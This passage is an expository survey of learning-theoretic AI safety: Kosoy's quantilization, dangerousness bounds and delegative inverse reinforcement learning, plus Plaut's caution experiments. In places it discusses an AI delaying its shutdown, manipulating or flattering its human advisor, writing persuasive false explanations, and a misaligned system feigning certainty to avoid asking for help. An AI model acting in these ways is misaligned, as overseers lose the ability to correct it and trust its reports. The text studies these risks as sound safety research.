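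A subjective bound gives no guarantee while the AI is still learning what the user believes. Kosoy proposes a safe baseline policy for this period, perhaps doing nothing or imitating a person. The AI would depart from this policy only as it learned which departures are safe.

Imitation guarantees roughly that the AI is as safe as the person it copies, apart from copying errors. This may not be enough if, as Kosoy expects, an aligned AI has to stop unaligned ones, which the person could not do alone.

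Quantilization, a method proposed by Taylor, lets the AI improve on the baseline by a limited amount. Kosoy's status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes it as sampling at random from some top fraction of the choices instead of taking the best one. The choices come from a trusted policy, such as a person's usual behavior. This limits departures from the baseline in the way described earlier. If the AI samples from the best 5%, no choice becomes more than 20 times as likely as it was under the baseline.

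Suppose an AI is choosing from 1,000 questions that a person might ask. One of them would manipulate the user, and it scores highest on the AI's measure of usefulness. The table compares three ways of choosing.

| Method | Chance of the manipulative question | Average rank among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the person | 0.1% | about 500th |
| Sample from the best 5% | 2% | about 25th |
| Take the best | 100% | 1st |

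Quantilization works well here because useful questions are common and manipulative ones are rare. Kosoy explicitly assumes that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a malicious one. The method guarantees only that the risk is at most a fixed multiple of the baseline risk. If the person would ask a harmful question one time in ten, a multiple of 20 guarantees nothing, because the bound exceeds 100%.

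The limit also has to apply to the policy as a whole. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten unusual steps, and a person would take each with probability 1%, so they would carry out the whole plan with probability 10⁻²⁰. Quantilizing once over complete policies multiplies this by at most 20, to 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Quantilizing separately at each step could raise the probability of each step to 20% and that of the whole plan to about 10⁻⁷, ten trillion times the original.

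### Whether running the AI makes things worse

A subjective regret bound can also fail if the AI is too weak to model its user accurately. The AI might then be able to cause a catastrophe without knowing that it shouldn't. Kosoy therefore proposed a second requirement, a dangerousness bound, which should hold even when the AI can't represent the user's beliefs.

The definition refers to an event S that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better system. It compares two policies, one that follows the baseline until S and one that follows the AI until S. At S, both switch to whatever is best according to the user's beliefs.

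> Dangerousness = expected utility with the baseline before S − expected utility with the AI before S

If this is zero or less, running the AI until S does no harm compared with following the baseline. The event matters because an AI may do well now while destroying later opportunities.

Suppose S occurs after 1,000 steps of a million-step run. The baseline earns nothing before S, and a better system then earns 1 per step, for a total of 999,000. The AI earns 1 per step before S but uses up resources, so at most 1/2 per step is possible afterward. Its total is 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,500, and the dangerousness is 498,500. If we compared the AI with a baseline that ran alone for all million steps and earned nothing, the AI would look like an improvement.

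Kosoy also applies the definition to shutdown. If the baseline is to comply and the user's stated beliefs favor shutting the AI down, an AI with low dangerousness might delay briefly. But it would not do something irreversible to the user to prevent the shutdown, because the permanent loss would raise its dangerousness.

It is uncertain whether an AI could meet this bound. Kosoy gives an argument that it could, which relies on testing how well the AI predicts a sample of the user's answers. But Kosoy also sees a counterargument if safety depends on debate, in which the user hears objections to each proposal. The AI may become sure of how the user would answer a question, but in the worst case it cannot be sure that no objection would change the answer.

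### Learning values from an advisor

Delegation is Kosoy's most fully developed way to transfer human knowledge and values to an agent. In the theorem described earlier, the agent knows the rewards and uses an advisor to avoid traps. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses the harder problem where the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function, so the advisor's actions have to convey both.

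This requires a more capable advisor than the "merely sane" one. The advisor may make random mistakes, but the more value an action loses, the less likely the advisor must be to take it. For example, an action that loses a share x of the long-run value might be e^(−βx) times as likely as the best action, where β measures how rational the advisor is.

The theorem requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the planning horizon. This exponent comes from balancing two losses. The agent acts alone when it expects to lose less than about t^(−1/3)/β, which adds up to t^(2/3)/β over t steps. It also delegates about t^(2/3) times and loses up to about 1/β each time. Both totals vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

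For a horizon of a million steps, t^(2/3) is 10,000. If β is 10,000, the advisor is 99% as likely to take an action that loses a single step's reward as to take the best one. An action that loses 0.1% of all value is about 1/22,000 as likely as the best one, and an action that loses half of all value is practically impossible. The advisor can therefore make small mistakes often, but it must almost never make large ones.

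### When the advisor becomes corrupt

The same theorem allows for corrupt states, in which the advisor's actions no longer convey the user's values. Someone may have sabotaged the channel, manipulated the operator or put another person in the operator's place. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that some policy can avoid corruption for a long time while keeping most of the attainable value. It also assumes that, until corruption occurs, the advisor acts as if corruption would lead the AI to do as much harm as possible.

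The proof uses a modified environment in which corruption actually has this worst possible result. An uncorrupted advisor behaves rationally in that environment, so an agent can learn from the advisor to do well there, which requires avoiding corruption. Because the agent can avoid corruption while giving up little, the same policy also does well in the true environment.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the second assumption much too strong. By the time a corruption occurs, the agent may already have learned enough to detect it and to continue without the advisor. The advisor must also recognize which actions lead to corruption. An operator who doesn't notice subtle flattery won't avoid it, and so can't teach the agent to.

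The theorem assumes that the advisor effectively knows the true environment, but an extension covers an advisor who only has beliefs about it. Suppose the advisor believes that action a is safe with probability 90%, and the agent's prior treats the advisor's beliefs as calibrated, meaning that events the advisor considers 90% likely happen 90% of the time. The agent then comes to perform as well as the best policy under those beliefs. In this example, it would choose a and survive with probability 0.9. This extension is an early version of the subjective regret bound, meant to pass on what the designer knows without writing an elaborate prior by hand.

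People can demonstrate a preference only if they are able to act on it. In Kosoy's example, most people would refuse to bet $100 on beating Garry Kasparov at chess. An AI watching them might be able to win the game for them, but it could not tell from the refusal whether they expected to lose, disliked chess or did not want the money.

Kosoy suggests letting the AI advise a human operator and learn from which advice the operator uses, because people can often recognize a good solution that they could not have found. But some advice could corrupt the operator, so the AI would first have to learn from a human advisor what kinds of advice are safe.

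### Can people judge what an AI is doing?

Taylor objected that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so once an AI has changed the situation. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, delegating the next step to the advisor doesn't protect against mistakes. Kosoy agreed this was a real problem. Even an AI that behaved exactly like the advisor would keep its reasoning in its own internal state, so the advisor could not take over and continue the same plan.

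Kosoy's answer was a "diary" in which the advisor writes down as much of the reasoning behind each action as possible. The diary is part of the environment, so the AI can learn how the advisor uses it. An advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors. An AI that takes only actions the advisor might take would therefore have to write the explanation before building the reactor.

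Taylor thought this essentially amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy agreed but saw an advantage in not having to add transparency by a separate method. The argument assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world. Persuasive but false entries would violate this assumption because they could corrupt the advisor. Kosoy said the idea needed a formal analysis with the advisor modeled as another learning agent.

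The advisor also has to be ready to act at any step, which is unrealistic if the AI acts many times a second. Treating ten steps as one action would give the advisor more time, but it would greatly weaken the guarantee. If the advisor takes the best action with probability 10% at each step, its chance of taking the best ten-step sequence is one in ten billion.

Taylor's other objection was about long-term predictions. Kosoy had considered a malicious hypothesis that matches ordinary experience until a pivotal moment, then predicts that harmful actions will pay off. A delegating AI would notice that its hypotheses disagreed about what the advisor would do then, and would let the advisor act. The advisor's choice would be evidence against the malicious hypothesis. Taylor replied that this works for questions that can be answered quickly, but that nobody can easily test a prediction about the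 distant future.

Kosoy conceded that traps make some uncertainties impossible to resolve by testing, so the AI must rely on what it has learned from the advisor, which amounts to human judgment. For example, two ways of storing nuclear waste might look equally safe for a century and differ only afterward. If the advisor has no reason to prefer one, delegation gives the AI no useful information. The commit-action counterexample shows that such ignorance can cause a learner to fail even when its advisor never makes a large mistake.

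### Traps in the 2023 programme

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies two problems that traps create. The Bayes-optimal policy becomes very hard to compute, and it is unclear what learning, or a rate of learning, should mean. The second problem is especially acute when other agents are involved, because they remember. If a trading partner never forgives a broken promise, breaking one is irreversible even if all the physical damage can be repaired.

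The report lists three lines of work on traps. One is the expanding safety envelope, although with a rich prior an agent can at best discover new safe actions approximately. Another is to look for approximation algorithms and score them relative to a baseline policy:

> Score = (algorithm's value − baseline's value) / (Bayes-optimal value − baseline's value)

If the baseline earns 0.2 on average, the algorithm 0.5 and the Bayes-optimal policy 0.8, the score is one half.

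The remaining proposal concerns "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs internally and learn from the results. Running a program is usually harmless, so such an agent can experiment freely with computations even when it can't experiment on the world. It could use what it learns to plan better. This might make a good policy easier to compute, but it wouldn't help with dangers the agent has no information about.

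Removing traps would not by itself give strong guarantees either. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an agent that must guess a password and can start again after each failure. Guessing a 20-bit password takes about half a million attempts on average, or ten million steps, even though the environment has a short description and the agent can get from any state to any other in about 20 steps. A learner that gets only one attempt needs evidence about the password from another source.

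### What infra-Bayesianism changes

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of the learning-theoretic programme, though it is often confused with the whole. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists it under a different problem from traps, nonrealizability, where the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. The real world is more complex than any agent in it, so no agent can model it completely and exactly.

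An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be a set of environments instead of a single one. For instance, a hypothesis might predict that every second digit of a sequence is 0 and leave the others completely open. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward in the worst environment in the set. For a hypothesis Φ, infra-Bayesian regret is

> Regret in Φ = highest worst-case value of any policy in Φ − worst-case value of the learner's policy in Φ

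Kosoy calls a collection of such hypotheses learnable if one family of policies makes this regret tend to zero for every hypothesis as γ tends to 1. When each hypothesis contains a single environment, this is the ordinary definition of a learnable class. The pair a-safe and b-safe, treated as two separate hypotheses, therefore remains unlearnable.

We can instead put both environments into one hypothesis. An agent that tosses a fair coin then has no infra-Bayesian regret, because no policy has a better worst case. Half of its runs still end in ruin. This is like merging the two into one environment with a hidden coin toss, except that the agent prepares for the worse case instead of the average.

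This pessimism can keep an agent safe when it has a harmless option. In the earlier example, a known action earns 1/2 per step, and an untried one leads to earning either 1 or 0 per step forever. If one hypothesis contains both possibilities, the agent sticks to the known action and has no infra-Bayesian regret. But if there is a second hypothesis in which the untried action is good, the agent faces the same dilemma as before, and its regret is at least 1/4 under one of the two hypotheses.

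Infra-Bayesianism therefore restates the obstacle without removing it. A theorist can use it to specify which uncertainties the agent should treat with caution and which it should try to resolve, but someone still has to make that choice. Any two hypotheses that require incompatible irreversible actions remain unlearnable.

Recent regret bounds are consistent with this. Kosoy analyzed an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits, where no action affects later rounds. In 2025, Alexander Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a general framework in which each decision has a set of possible outcome distributions. Nature may choose a distribution from this set adversarially in each round, even in response to earlier rounds.

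Reinforcement learning fits into the 2025 framework if each decision is a complete policy for one episode. The agent has the same decisions, with the same worst-case values, in every round, so a fatal choice ruins only one episode. The bounds require much weaker assumptions about what the agent can model, but they do not cover a single run in which the agent can permanently ruin its prospects.

### Plaut's agenda on generalization and caution

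Plaut's programme starts from the failures of existing machine learning systems. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* argues that many safety failures occur because a system behaves badly in situations unlike those in its training. The danger is greatest when an error is irreparable. Plaut prefers this word to "irreversible" because people can make up for some errors they cannot undo.

Like Kosoy, Plaut doubts that designers can specify the right goal completely in advance. One example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and then finds a vase there. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so the robot should ask. If nobody is available, it should fall back on something safe.

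Kosoy wants a system that does as well as possible according to its user's beliefs and values, which may mean doing things the user could never do, whereas Plaut and colleagues require their learner only to do nearly as well as its mentor. They also assume the mentor follows a fixed policy, so their theorem has no counterpart to the corrupt states in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Plaut accepts the objection that a misaligned system could pretend to be certain and never ask. The method is intended as part of training, not as a monitor for catching hostile systems. It is meant to make the system uncertain about its objective, which gives it a reason to seek information. Plaut also counts the change from supervised to unsupervised operation among the unfamiliar situations in which good behavior may not carry over.

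Unlike Kosoy's agenda, Plaut's has been tested experimentally, with mixed results. Plaut and other researchers gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers. Telling the models exactly when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. A shorter prompt that only mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that any mention of safety might have produced these gains, since the experiment didn't test a safety prompt without the option to quit.

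Recognizing an unfamiliar situation was harder in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level.

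One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer the agent went without finishing, the more likely it was to have received help. This works only because reaching the wrong goal does no harm in the game. If the wrong goal were a trap, the agent might reach it before asking. Plaut suggests testing this by changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal.
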